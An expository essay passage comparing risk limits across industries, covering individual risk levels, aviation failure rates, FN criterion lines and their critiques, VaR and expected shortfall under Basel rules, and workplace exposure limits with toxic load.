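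The number of expected deaths that a limit on individual risk allows depends on how many people are exposed. If everyone near a plant faces a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year, the expected toll is one death a century in a village of 100 people and ten a year in a city of 100,000.

Employers could also meet such a limit by spreading the danger over more people. Suppose a job has a 1 in 500 risk of death per year, twice the limit for workers. If four people each do it for three months, each person's risk for the year is 1 in 2,000, but the expected number of deaths is the same. HSE prevents this by assessing the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed period of exposure. It mentions employers who might dismiss and replace workers to keep each one's exposure short.

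Averages over a population can hide the people most at risk. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain per year, which is within the broadly acceptable range. But tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks faced a greater risk, and HSE responded with enforcement and publicity. HSE says the upper limits rarely make a difference. For example, the death rate in agriculture, forestry and fishing was about 1 in 13,000 a year in 1999/2000, far below the limit for workers.

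Nuclear safety in Britain now has its own regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) set an upper level of 1 in 10,000 a year for a person's risk of death from accidents at a nuclear site, and a lower level of 1 in a million. A consultation draft of the next edition, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps both figures. These levels guide inspectors and have no legal force of their own. A plant above the upper level can keep operating if its owner shows that no further reduction in risk is reasonably practicable in the short term, but ONR then expects a plan to reduce it.

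Yearly figures also average risk over time. Suppose a three-day repair exposes a worker to risk at a rate of 1 in 100 a year. The yearly average is about 1 in 12,000, which is below the upper level even though the rate during the repair is a hundred times that level. The draft warns inspectors against justifications that rely solely on averaging risk over a longer period, and adds that operators should not change how often they carry out an activity simply to lower the yearly figure.

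### One failure in a billion flight-hours

Aviation rules limit the probability of a failure, regardless of how many people are on board. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which looks to other industries for models, cites the American rule that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight-hour.

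The International Federation of Airworthiness explains this figure as a share of a larger allowance. All of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. Limiting each failure this way therefore keeps the total within the objective only if there are no more than about 100 such failures. An aircraft with 300 such possible failures, each just within its limit, could have up to three accidents per 10 million hours.

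The probability in this limit is also averaged over flight hours. *AC 25.1309-1B*, a US Federal Aviation Administration circular on system safety, has a section on calculating the "average probability per flight hour". Suppose a fault can cause a crash only on landing, with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per landing. On ten-hour flights the average is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which just meets the limit, but on one-hour flights it is 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit.

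If all 100 failures are at their limit and every accident kills everyone on board, each passenger faces a risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour whether the aircraft carries 50 people or 500. The larger aircraft has ten times as many expected deaths per flight-hour because it carries ten times as many people. Such a rule protects each passenger equally and gives no extra weight to a crash that kills 500.

### How an FN curve works

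Regulators who want to limit large accidents often use an *FN curve*. It shows, for each number n, the frequency F(n) of accidents that kill n *or more* people, usually per year. To draw one, an analyst lists the possible accidents, estimates how often each would happen and how many people it would kill, and adds up the frequencies, starting with the deadliest accident.

Suppose a facility has three kinds of accident. One kills 1 person and happens 0.01 times a year on average, one kills 10 and happens 0.001 times a year, and one kills 100 and happens 0.0001 times a year. F(n) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least n people. Only the largest accident kills more than 10, so F(n) is 0.0001 for every n from 11 to 100. It is 0.0011 for n from 2 to 10, and 0.0111 for n = 1. Graphs of F(n) usually have logarithmic scales on both axes, where each step multiplies by ten, because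 deaths and frequencies vary so widely.

The curve also contains the expected number of deaths. An accident that kills 10 people contributes its frequency to F(1), F(2) and so on up to F(10), which is ten times in all. Adding up the whole curve therefore counts each accident once for every person it kills:

expected deaths per year = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

For this facility, the sum is 0.0111 + 9 × 0.0011 + 90 × 0.0001 = 0.03. Each kind of accident contributes 0.01.

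A *criterion line* sets a maximum C(n) for each point on the curve, and a facility passes if F(n) ≤ C(n) for every n. Each point on the line is thus a chance cap, with n setting the harm level and C(n) the permitted probability. (The caps concern frequencies, but for rare accidents a yearly frequency is almost the same as a yearly probability.) The line usually has the form

C(n) = L/n^α

On logarithmic scales this is a straight line with slope −α. L is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person.

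HSE gives one such point for a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical plant next to a housing estate. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. For nuclear sites, ONR's upper level for accidents that kill 100 or more is 1 in 100,000 a year, and its lower level is 1 in 10 million.

A single point, like any chance cap, treats all accidents beyond it alike. Suppose two plants each stand beside a town of 10,000 people. The first has an accident once every 1,000 years on average, which kills 100 residents, and the wind determines which ones. The second has an accident once every 100,000 years on average, which kills the whole town. Every resident of both towns has a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, and both plants have 0.1 expected deaths a year. HSE's point rules out the first plant, whose accident is five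 times as likely as the point allows, and permits the second.

Extending the point into a line removes this anomaly, but how far each plant exceeds the limit then depends on the line's slope. A line with slope −1 through HSE's point is C(n) = 0.01/n, and both plants exceed it by a factor of 10. With slope −2, the line is C(n) = 0.5/n², which the first plant exceeds by a factor of 20 and the second by a factor of 2,000.

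ONR limits radiation doses in a similar way. Accidents that would give someone off the site a dose of 10 to 100 millisieverts should happen at most once in 100 years, those of 100 to 1,000 millisieverts at most once in 1,000 years, and anything larger at most once in 10,000 years. ONR has calculated that a facility that just meets all these limits gives the most exposed person off the site an average risk of death of about 1 in 100,000 a year. The limits themselves also use an average, because the 2014 edition calculates each accident's dose as the expected value over possible weather conditions.

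### What a line implies about expected deaths

Earlier, a single chance cap limited expected harm only if harm had a maximum. A whole criterion line can do better, because it keeps lowering the permitted frequency as accidents get larger. The highest possible number of expected deaths for a facility that passes is

C(1) + C(2) + C(3) + …

With a slope of −2 and L = 0.01, this sum never exceeds about 0.0164, however many people live nearby, so the line also caps expected deaths. With a slope of −1, the sum has no upper limit unless the number of deaths in one accident is also capped. The sum grows slowly as that cap rises. With the same L, it reaches about 0.05 if no accident can kill more than 100 people and about 0.075 if the cap is 1,000.

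These are worst cases, and most facilities that just meet the line have far fewer expected deaths. Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, gives an example with a slope of −1. A facility with only one size of accident that just meets the line has 0.01 expected deaths a year, whatever that size is. A facility whose curve touches the line at every number of deaths also just meets it, but has 0.075 expected deaths a year, 7.5 times as many.

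The facility with three kinds of accident shows how this happens. Each kind on its own would just meet the line 0.01/n. Together they triple the expected deaths but exceed the line by only 11%, because the curve is compared with the line at one value of n at a time, and the more frequent small accidents hardly affect the curve at large n.

### Evans and Verlander's objections

The best-known critique of criterion lines is by Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*. They argue that the lines can lead to unreasonable conclusions and are inconsistent, and they recommend minimising expected disutility instead. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the argument with a single number for each facility:

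v = the largest value of F(n)/C(n) over all n

A facility passes if v is at most 1, so the result depends only on the point where the curve is highest relative to the line.

The result can be unreasonable, as with the line C(n) = 0.01/n². Suppose one facility has only accidents that kill exactly ten people, at a frequency of 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ a year. It fails because the limit for ten or more deaths is 1 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Another facility passes with a curve that lies exactly on the line up to 100 deaths and is zero beyond that.

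| | Only ten-death accidents | On the line up to 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| v | 1.01 | 1 |
| Verdict | fails | passes |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Expected squared deaths per year | 0.010 | 0.087 |

The facility that passes has 16 times as many expected deaths as the one that fails. A strong dislike of large accidents can't justify the verdict either. If the disutility of an accident is the square of the number of deaths, the facility that passes is still almost nine times worse. It has more accidents killing at least n people for every n up to 100 except n = 10, where it has 1% fewer, so only someone who cared about almost nothing except whether a tenth person dies would prefer it.

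An inspector might overlook a 1% excess because the estimates are so rough, but the problem also arises with much larger excesses. If the ten-death accidents were five times as frequent, that facility would exceed the line fivefold and still be better than the other one on both measures.

Evans and Verlander consider inconsistency the more serious objection. Suppose two facilities are each judged against the line 1/n. One has 0.1 accidents a year that kill 10 people, and the other has 0.01 accidents a year that kill 100. Both have a v of 1, so both are just tolerable. If a regulator treats them as one system, the system's allowance should be the sum of the two allowances, 2/n. The combined system should then be just tolerable too, but its v is only 0.55. Accidents that kill at least 10 people have a frequency of 0.11 against an allowance of 0.2, and those that kill at least 100 have a frequency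 of 0.01 against an allowance of 0.02.

Two facilities that both fail can pass when combined. If the accidents in this example are each 1.5 times as frequent, each facility has a v of 1.5, but the combined system has a v of about 0.83. An operator could get two intolerable plants approved by having them assessed as one system.

This can't happen with a cap on expected deaths. Each facility in the original example has an expected toll of one death a year, so together they have two, which equals the sum of their allowances. Expected disutilities add up in the same way for any disutility function. The facilities' largest ratios may not add up, because each facility may reach its largest ratio at a different number of deaths.

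The example assumes that allowances add up when facilities merge. If the regulator instead applies the original line of 1/n to the combined system, v is 1.1 and the system fails, although each half passes. An expected-harm cap that stays fixed after a merger has the same problem, as the two facilities with an expected harm of 6 showed. HSE therefore has to define what counts as a single activity. It counts everything one company controls at one location, a whole pipeline, or a railway line carrying dangerous goods. Such a definition discourages mergers that exist only on paper, but it doesn't remove the inconsistency, since one company's site may contain several very different hazards.

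### How much extra weight a slope gives

Høj shows that the slope of a criterion line corresponds to an exponent in a disutility function. A facility with only one size of accident, killing n people with frequency f, passes if

f × n^α ≤ L

The left side is its expected disutility if an accident that kills n people has disutility n^α. With a slope of −1, one accident with a hundred deaths counts as much as a hundred accidents with one death each. With a slope of −2, it counts as much as 10,000 such accidents, and with a slope of −3, as much as a million.

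Høj converts these weights into money, assuming that preventing one death is worth 7 million Swiss francs. With a slope of −2, each death in a 100-death accident counts for 700 million francs, so the accident counts for about 69 billion francs more than 100 separate deaths would. With a slope of −3, the extra weight for an accident that kills 1,000 people is about 7,000 trillion francs, while the world's yearly economic output is less than 100 trillion.

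Large accidents cause harms beyond the deaths, such as evacuations and lost public trust. Høj recommends estimating these harms directly instead of choosing a slope to represent them. This seems right where estimates are available, because there is no general reason for indirect harms to grow with the square of the number of deaths. For example, a chemical leak may force a city to evacuate without killing anyone, while a coach crash that kills 40 people may disrupt only one road.

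Someone who wants to give large accidents extra weight can do so without a criterion line, by limiting the sum of f × n² over all possible accidents. This sum uses the whole curve and adds up correctly when facilities merge, whereas a criterion line judges a facility by the worst point on its curve.

### The case for criterion lines

HSE gives several reasons for keeping upper limits on risk, including limits on large accidents. Its main objection to relying on costs and benefits alone is that this sets no upper bound on risk. HSE believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable because harm is too likely, or because the consequences would be too extreme "however small the likelihood". This objection also applies to Evans and Verlander's recommendation to only minimise expected disutility. It supports criterion lines less strongly, since a cap on expected disutility would also set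 an upper bound.

HSE also says that FN curves have drawbacks but are a helpful tool "in the absence of much else", and describes its criteria as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. A facility that passes must still reduce its risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In the comparison above, this would apply to the facility with 0.016 expected deaths a year, which passes the line. This requirement partly answers Evans and Verlander's first objection, because the line is only one of several tests, but the safer facility would still fail that test.

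ONR has a different defence for its limit on accidents with 100 or more deaths: it uses the number of deaths as a stand-in for other effects of a major accident, such as environmental damage and clean-up costs. Most of the deaths would come from very low doses of radiation to very large populations, and ONR counts them over 100 years. They would therefore look more like a hundred separate deaths than like one disaster, and nobody could say which cancers the accident had caused. The limit makes sense as a limit on large releases of radioactive material, but has little to do with a special horror of many people dying together.

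Criterion lines are also easy to read. An inspector can see from the graph which size of accident breaks the limit, whereas a single figure for expected disutility doesn't show whether the problem is one rare disaster or many small accidents. This is a good reason to draw the curve, but the inspector can still base the verdict on more than its worst point.

### Do people want large accidents to count for more?

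Steep criterion lines are often justified by *catastrophe aversion*, a preference for many small accidents over one large one with the same expected number of deaths. If the public has this preference, a regulator might respect it even without a theory that supports it.

The evidence for any fixed rule is weak. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff drew on several empirical studies to argue against basing policy on any function of the number of deaths. They argued that an accident's impact depends heavily on what it leads people to expect, so one that does little direct harm can have enormous consequences if people come to think that worse accidents are likely. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, caused no immediate deaths but did lasting damage to public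 confidence in nuclear power. A familiar kind of accident, such as a train crash, can kill many people with little effect on public confidence in trains.

This undermines a slope of −1 as much as a slope of −2, because both use the number of deaths to measure how bad an accident is. But it also gives regulators a reason to worry about some accidents more than their death tolls alone would justify, particularly in new industries, where people learn the most from one failure about what else might go wrong.

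In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017), Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed research on people's attitudes to such risks and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. One possible reason is that, with expected deaths held fixed, the riskier option offers a better chance that nobody dies. If the choice is between 100 certain deaths and a 1% chance of 10,000, the gamble gives a 99% chance of saving everyone. Someone may choose it for that chance and still think that 10,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 10,000 scattered ones.

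HSE's own figure comes from a political decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where a major accident could have affected the surrounding population. After Parliament had discussed reports on the danger and the operators had made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. That decision is some evidence of what British society would accept at one site, for accidents of roughly that size. But a line of any slope can pass through a single point, so the decision can't show how much more a larger accident should count.

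## Is there a cap that also limits how bad the worst cases are?

A chance cap limits how often harm exceeds the level c, but not by how much, so Option D passes no matter how large its accident is. A criterion line fixes this by setting a separate limit for every size of accident. Bank regulators have adopted a simpler solution: they measure the average loss in the worst few percent of cases.

### Value at risk and CVaR

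The *value at risk* (VaR) of an activity at the 99% level is the smallest amount that harm stays within in at least 99% of trials. Statisticians call such a cut-off a *quantile*. If α is the fraction of trials that may go over,

VaR = the smallest v for which P(X ≤ v) ≥ 1 − α

A chance cap is equivalent to a limit on VaR, since P(X > c) is at most δ exactly when the VaR at level 1 − δ is at most c. The regulator's chance cap therefore requires a 99.9% VaR of at most 10. Option B fails with a VaR of 500, while option D passes with a VaR of 0 because it does no harm in 99.95% of years.

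*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which banks usually call *expected shortfall*, is the average harm in the worst fraction α of trials. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) describes it as the average of the losses beyond the VaR, and assumes for simplicity that the probability distribution has no jumps.

The regulator's options do have jumps, so the definition needs more care. Under Option D, only 0.05% of years have an accident. Averaging the years with harm above the 99% VaR, which is 0, gives 100,000, and averaging the years with harm at or above it gives 50. Neither is the average of the worst 1% of years, which consists of all the accident years plus enough harmless ones to make up the 1%:

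(0.05% × 100,000 + 0.95% × 0) / 1% = 5,000

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to cases like this.

| Option | Expected harm | 99% VaR | CVaR, worst 1% | CVaR cap of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | passes |
| B | 5 | 0 | 500 | fails |
| C | 11 | 11 | 11 | passes |
| D | 50 | 0 | 5,000 | fails |

A CVaR cap of 50 rules out both options with rare accidents. It also permits C, which slightly exceeded both of the regulator's original caps.

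### A formula that finds the worst cases by itself

Calculating CVaR from the definition means finding the VaR first. Rockafellar and Uryasev's main result avoids this step:

CVaR = the minimum over t of t + E[max(X − t, 0)]/α

Here t is a provisional cut-off, and max(X − t, 0) is the amount by which harm exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't. The expected value averages this excess over all trials, and dividing by α turns that into an average over only the worst fraction α of trials. If t is the VaR, the sum is the VaR plus the average excess beyond it in the worst trials, which is the CVaR.

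No other value of t gives a lower result. Raising t by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts P(X > t)/α times that amount from the second. The total therefore falls as long as more than a fraction α of trials exceed t, and stops falling once t reaches the VaR. For Option A with α at 1%, t = 0 gives 800, t = 8 gives 8, and t = 10 gives 10. For Option D, t = 0 gives 5,000 and t = 1,000 gives 5,950.

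The formula makes CVaR much easier to minimise than VaR. VaR estimated from a list of scenarios can rise and fall irregularly as the portfolio changes slightly, so a search may stop at a portfolio that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that if losses are a convex function of the portfolio, the expression in the formula is convex in the portfolio and t together. A search can then adjust both at once without getting stuck at such a portfolio.

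The same formula explains the ramp that engineers use in place of a chance cap's step. CVaR is at most c whenever some t below c satisfies

E[max(X − t, 0)/(c − t)] ≤ α

The quantity in brackets is a ramp that starts at t and reaches 1 when harm is c.

### What a CVaR cap guarantees

If CVaR is at most c, the activity also meets a chance cap at c with δ = α. If it didn't, more than a fraction α of trials would exceed c. Every trial in the worst fraction α would then exceed c, and so would their average, which is the CVaR.

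For harm that is never negative, CVaR also has simple limits in terms of the mean:

E[X] ≤ CVaR ≤ E[X]/α

The lower limit holds because the worst trials can't be better than average, so a CVaR cap of 50 also keeps expected harm to at most 50. No chance cap can limit expected harm unless harm has a maximum. The upper limit holds because the worst trials contribute α × CVaR to the mean and the others contribute at least zero, so an expected-harm cap of 10 guarantees only that the CVaR for the worst 1% is at most 1,000. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses a version of the upper limit, with an allowance for estimation error, to show how little a cap on expected cost guarantees about a learning agent's worst runs.

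The protection also extends beyond c. A CVaR cap of 50 on the worst 1% of trials limits the probability of x or more units of harm to at most 0.5/x, for any x above 50. B's accident of 500 units could have a probability of at most 0.1%, so it would have to become ten times rarer. D's accident of 100,000 units would have to become a hundred times rarer.

Drawing lots between options is also less effective for getting around a CVaR cap. The two mixtures that met the original caps, one using B in 10% of years and the other using D in 4%, with A in the remaining years, have CVaRs of about 57 and 208, so both fail. An operator could still run B in 8% of years, with a CVaR of about 47, unless the regulator applies the cap after the draw.

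### Two loans can look riskier than one

VaR has a second defect: the VaR of two risks combined can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose a bank makes a loan of 100 that has a 4% probability of total loss. The 95% VaR is 0, because the borrower repays in 96% of cases. If the bank makes two such loans and the defaults are independent, the probability of at least one default is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%. Because this exceeds 5%, the VaR of the pair is 100.

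| Lending | Expected loss | 95% VaR | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to one borrower | 4 | 0 | 80 |
| 100 to each of two independent borrowers | 8 | 100 | 103.2 |
| 200 to one borrower | 8 | 0 | 160 |

A VaR limit of 50 would let the bank lend 200 to a single borrower but not split it between two. Splitting the money makes some loss more likely, but it cuts the probability of losing everything from 4% to 0.16%. VaR reflects only the higher chance of some loss here. CVaR also reflects the size of the loss, and it falls from 160 to 103.2 with the split.

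This is another form of the splitting problem from moral philosophy, because a risk just below a probability threshold doesn't count until another risk pushes the total over it.

### Coherent risk measures

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four *coherent*. For a measure ρ and uncertain harms X and Y, they are:

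- *Monotonicity*: if X is never greater than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- *Translation invariance*: adding a certain harm a raises the measure by a, so ρ(X + a) = ρ(X) + a.
- *Positive homogeneity*: multiplying the harm by a positive number multiplies the measure by the same number, so ρ(2X) = 2ρ(X).
- *Subadditivity*: combining two risks never makes the measure greater than the sum of the two, so ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

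VaR has the first three properties but lacks subadditivity, as the loan example shows. CVaR has all four, but the expected value and the worst possible harm do too, so coherence alone doesn't determine which measure to use.

Subadditivity lets a bank divide an overall limit among its trading desks. If ten desks each have a CVaR of at most 5 million, the bank's total CVaR is at most 50 million, however their losses are related. This isn't true of VaR in general. Ten independent loans of the kind described above each have a 95% VaR of 0, but their combined 95% VaR is 200.

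Subadditivity is less clearly an advantage when the harm is to people. Suppose a regulator allows each of two facilities a CVaR of 60 and adds the allowances if they merge. If their harms follow the same distribution as the two loans, each facility has a CVaR of 80 and fails, but the merged facility passes, because its CVaR is 103.2 and its allowance is 120. Evans and Verlander objected to the same result with criterion lines. Pooling loans makes a bank safer because the same capital covers both, but merging two chemical plants on paper doesn't make the people living near them any safer.

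Positive homogeneity is also questionable when disutility is nonlinear, as in the town with too few hospital beds. A regulator can allow for this by converting casualties into disutility before calculating CVaR, but then has to choose the disutility function.

### The Basel Committee's change of measure

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum for bank supervisors from around the world, sets standards for how much capital banks should hold against losses. The standards require more capital for riskier positions rather than forbidding them, so a bank's capital limits how much risk it can take. In 1996 the Committee extended the standards to the *trading book*, the assets that a bank holds for trading. According to *In-depth introduction*, an explainer on Risk.net, banks could use either a standardised method or their own internal models, and the Committee chose VaR as the measure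 for those models. *Hull and White on the pros and cons of expected shortfall* says that VaR at the 99% level over a ten-day horizon was used for almost 20 years.

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 showed that banks had too little capital to absorb their trading losses. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall. The Committee's second consultation document, *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), set the level at 97.5%. It criticised VaR for failing to capture "tail risk", the risk of rare, very large losses, and noted that the existing rules had given banks an incentive to take it on.

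Suppose a trader sells insurance against a market crash that has a 0.9% probability of happening within ten days and would cost the bank 100 million. The 99% VaR is zero, however large the payout. The 97.5% expected shortfall is 0.9% × 100 million / 2.5%, or 36 million, and it doubles if the payout doubles.

Models and Risk's *An evaluation of the Basel III market risk proposals* (2013) points out that the Committee lowered the level from 99% to 97.5% when it replaced VaR with expected shortfall. This did not relax the requirement, because expected shortfall is always at least as high as VaR at the same level. For normally distributed losses, 99% VaR and 97.5% expected shortfall are almost equal, at about 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. For many portfolios with more extreme tails, 97.5% expected shortfall is higher.

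The Basel Committee (2016) adopted expected shortfall in its final standard, saying it would help maintain adequate capital during significant market stress. The Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* replaced that standard in 2019 but kept expected shortfall for internal models. The version published by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, has an effective date of 1 January 2023.

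A Basel standard binds banks only once national authorities adopt it, and many have been slow to do so. The European Union postponed its trading-book rules by two years and then, in June 2026, adopted three years of relief starting in January 2027, subject to objections from the European Parliament and member governments. The relief includes a multiplier that temporarily offsets higher capital requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* describes it as a delay until the end of 2029, while the EU waits to see what the United States and Britain do. *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the European Commission was still working on permanent changes in December 2026.

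Even where the rules apply, few banks may use expected shortfall directly, because only internal models require it and banks can choose the standardised method instead. Bank of Montreal and UBS chose the standardised method (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) found that the EU's temporary relief had done little to encourage the use of internal models. Risk managers expected further reform to increase their use only slightly (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). Expected shortfall still influenced the standardised method, since the Committee used it at the 97.5% level to calibrate the 2013 version.

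### Can results show whether a forecast was right?

Supervisors *backtest* a bank's model by comparing its past forecasts with what happened. For VaR, they can count the days when losses exceeded the forecast. At the 99% level, a year of 250 trading days should have two or three such days. Expected shortfall is harder to test because it depends on the size of those losses as well as their number.

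The Committee's solution was to keep testing VaR. Carver notes in *Back-testing expected shortfall* that this leaves out the tail, which was the main reason for the change. Suppose two models forecast the same VaR, but one puts the average loss beyond it at 12 million and the other at 120 million. Counting the days when losses exceed VaR can't show which model is right.

The statistician Tilmann Gneiting raised a deeper objection to expected shortfall in 2011. A common way to compare forecasters is to penalize each forecast based on what happens, using a function that gives the correct forecast the lowest average penalty. Gneiting showed that no such function exists for expected shortfall alone, although such functions exist for the mean and, under mild conditions, for VaR.

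Option D shows why. Its CVaR for the worst 1% of years is 5,000, the same as for a facility that causes exactly 5,000 units of harm every year. If a penalty function always gave the correct CVaR the lowest average penalty, 5,000 would have the lowest for both facilities. It would also have the lowest for a coin toss between them, because the average penalty for the coin toss is the average of theirs. But the coin toss has a CVaR of 7,375, since its worst 1% consists of 0.025% with 100,000 units of harm and 0.975% with 5,000, so the forecast with the lowest average penalty would be wrong. Ranking options by CVaR also violates the independence axiom, because mixing two equally bad options with the same third option can make one worse than the other.

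Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel provided a reply in 2016 by showing that penalty functions do exist for VaR and expected shortfall *together*. If a forecaster gives v for the VaR and a positive number e for the expected shortfall, and the actual loss is x, one such penalty is

ln e + (v + max(x − v, 0)/α)/e

The bracketed part is the expression from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, so its average is lowest when v is the VaR, and that lowest average is the expected shortfall, S. The average penalty is then ln e + S/e, which is lowest when e = S. The forecaster therefore gets the lowest average penalty by reporting both the VaR and the expected shortfall correctly.

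To judge whether one bank's model is adequate, a supervisor doesn't need to rank forecasters, only to check whether losses beyond the VaR are about as large on average as the model predicted. In an article on the website of MSCI, a financial data company, Fabrizio Anfuso of Credit Suisse argued that a workable test of expected shortfall would leave no reason to keep the VaR test. Gneiting's result is therefore a weaker objection to expected shortfall than it first appears. Scarce data is a more serious problem, because the worst 2.5% of a trading year is only about six days.

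### What the choice of α leaves undecided

A CVaR cap requires a regulator to choose α as well as c, and the choice can decide which options pass.

| Worst fraction α | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 5 | 11 | 50 |
| 10% | 8 | 50 | 11 | 500 |
| 1% | 8 | 500 | 11 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 11 | 50,000 |
| 0.01% | 8 | 500 | 11 | 100,000 |

When α is 100%, CVaR is the expected harm, and all four options meet a cap of 50. As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst possible harm, so the cap becomes a sure cap. Rockafellar and Uryasev mention 10%, 5% and 1% as the usual values of α, but these are conventions in finance. An industry whose disasters happen once in 10,000 years has no particular reason to adopt them.

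If an activity does no harm in at least 99% of trials, its CVaR for the worst 1% is exactly 100 times its expected harm, so for such an activity a CVaR cap of 50 is the same as an expected-harm cap of 0.5. The CVaR cap is better than lowering the expected-harm cap to 0.5 for all activities because it can still allow steady, moderate harm like Option A's.

CVaR is still an ordinary average within the worst fraction of trials. A 1% chance of 500 units and a 0.01% chance of 50,000 units both have a CVaR of 500 for the worst 1% of trials, so any cap on it allows both or neither. Someone who considers the larger accident more than a hundred times as bad needs a different measure. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of measures that replace max(X − t, 0)/α in the CVaR formula with other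 functions of X − t. For example, (X − t) + k(X − t)² gives the mean plus k times the variance. The variance is about 2,500 for the smaller accident and 250,000 for the larger one, so this measure distinguishes them, but the regulator has to choose k.

Making α smaller would also separate the two accidents, but it would make the estimates less reliable. Keswani and colleagues' upper bound on the error in an estimated CVaR is proportional to 1/√α, so reducing α from 1% to 0.01% makes the bound ten times as large.

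## Can limits on averages and on single events be combined?

A regulator can require both an expected-harm cap of 10 and a chance cap of 0.1%. Of the four options, only A meets both. Requiring both also limits the size of rare accidents, which the chance cap alone does not do. An accident with a probability of 0.05% can do at most 20,000 units of harm, because a larger one would raise the expected harm above 10.

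Regulators of harmful exposure often combine limits in this way, though most of their averages are over time, not over possible outcomes. An eight-hour average, for example, applies to the air a worker actually breathes. Like the limit on the power plant's yearly emissions, it limits an average if a trial lasts a minute and caps a single outcome if a trial lasts a shift. The reason for several limits is usually biological, since the same substance can do different kinds of damage over minutes, months and years.

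### Averages and ceilings for workplace air

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2016) gives some airborne substances a *ceiling*, which a worker's exposure must never exceed. If instant measurement isn't feasible, the ceiling applies to a 15-minute average instead. Other substances have a limit on average exposure over an eight-hour shift. A third type, the *short-term exposure limit*, is generally a limit that average exposure over any 15 minutes of the day should not exceed. *Occupational Exposure Limits*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, explains that ceilings and short-term limits are for substances that have toxic effects within a short time. The eight-hour average is better suited to damage that builds up slowly.

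Some substances have limits on both average and short-term exposure. For benzene, *Permissible Exposure Limits*, from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, cites an eight-hour average limit of 1 part per million (ppm) and a short-term limit of 5 ppm. The average limit alone would let a worker breathe 32 ppm for 15 minutes if the air was clean for the rest of the shift, while the short-term limit alone would allow 5 ppm all day. Under both limits, a worker can spend at most 96 minutes of a shift at 5 ppm.

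The two limits can be much further apart. Manganese in welding fumes can damage the nervous system over years of exposure. In *Adoption of Rules to Reduce Manganese Permissible Exposure Limit* (2021), Oregon's workplace safety agency lowered the eight-hour average limit to 0.1 milligrams per cubic metre but kept a ceiling of 5. A worker exposed at the ceiling uses up the whole day's allowance in 9.6 minutes. The ceiling therefore makes a difference only to bursts shorter than that, because longer ones would already break the average limit.

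### When a short, strong exposure is worse

An eight-hour average treats concentration and time as interchangeable, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. For many gases this is wrong. HSE advises on building near British chemical sites, and for this it estimates which exposures would cause severe distress to almost everyone in the area, serious injuries to some people and possibly the deaths of the most susceptible. HSE's *Assessment of the Dangerous Toxic Load (DTL) for Specified Level of Toxicity* measures exposure by its *toxic load*:

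toxic load = Cⁿ × t

Here C is the concentration, t is the duration and n depends on the substance. If n is 1, the load is the ordinary dose, concentration multiplied by time. If n is 2, as for chlorine and ammonia, concentration matters more. Breathing a concentration of 10 for 60 minutes gives the same dose, 600, as breathing a concentration of 40 for 15 minutes, but with n equal to 2 the loads are 6,000 and 24,000.

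HSE's figures imply the following concentrations for reaching the same level of harm:

| Substance | n | Over 15 minutes (ppm) | Over 60 minutes (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl isocyanate | 1 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Chlorine | 2 | 85 | 42 |
| Hydrogen sulphide | 4 | 604 | 427 |
| Carbon dioxide | 8 | 75,000 | 63,000 |

If an exposure is a quarter as long, people can tolerate four times the concentration of methyl isocyanate, but only a 19% higher concentration of carbon dioxide. A limit on toxic load is therefore equivalent to a limit on the average when n is 1, and comes close to a ceiling when n is large. For values of n in between, the single formula partly limits both the average and the peaks.

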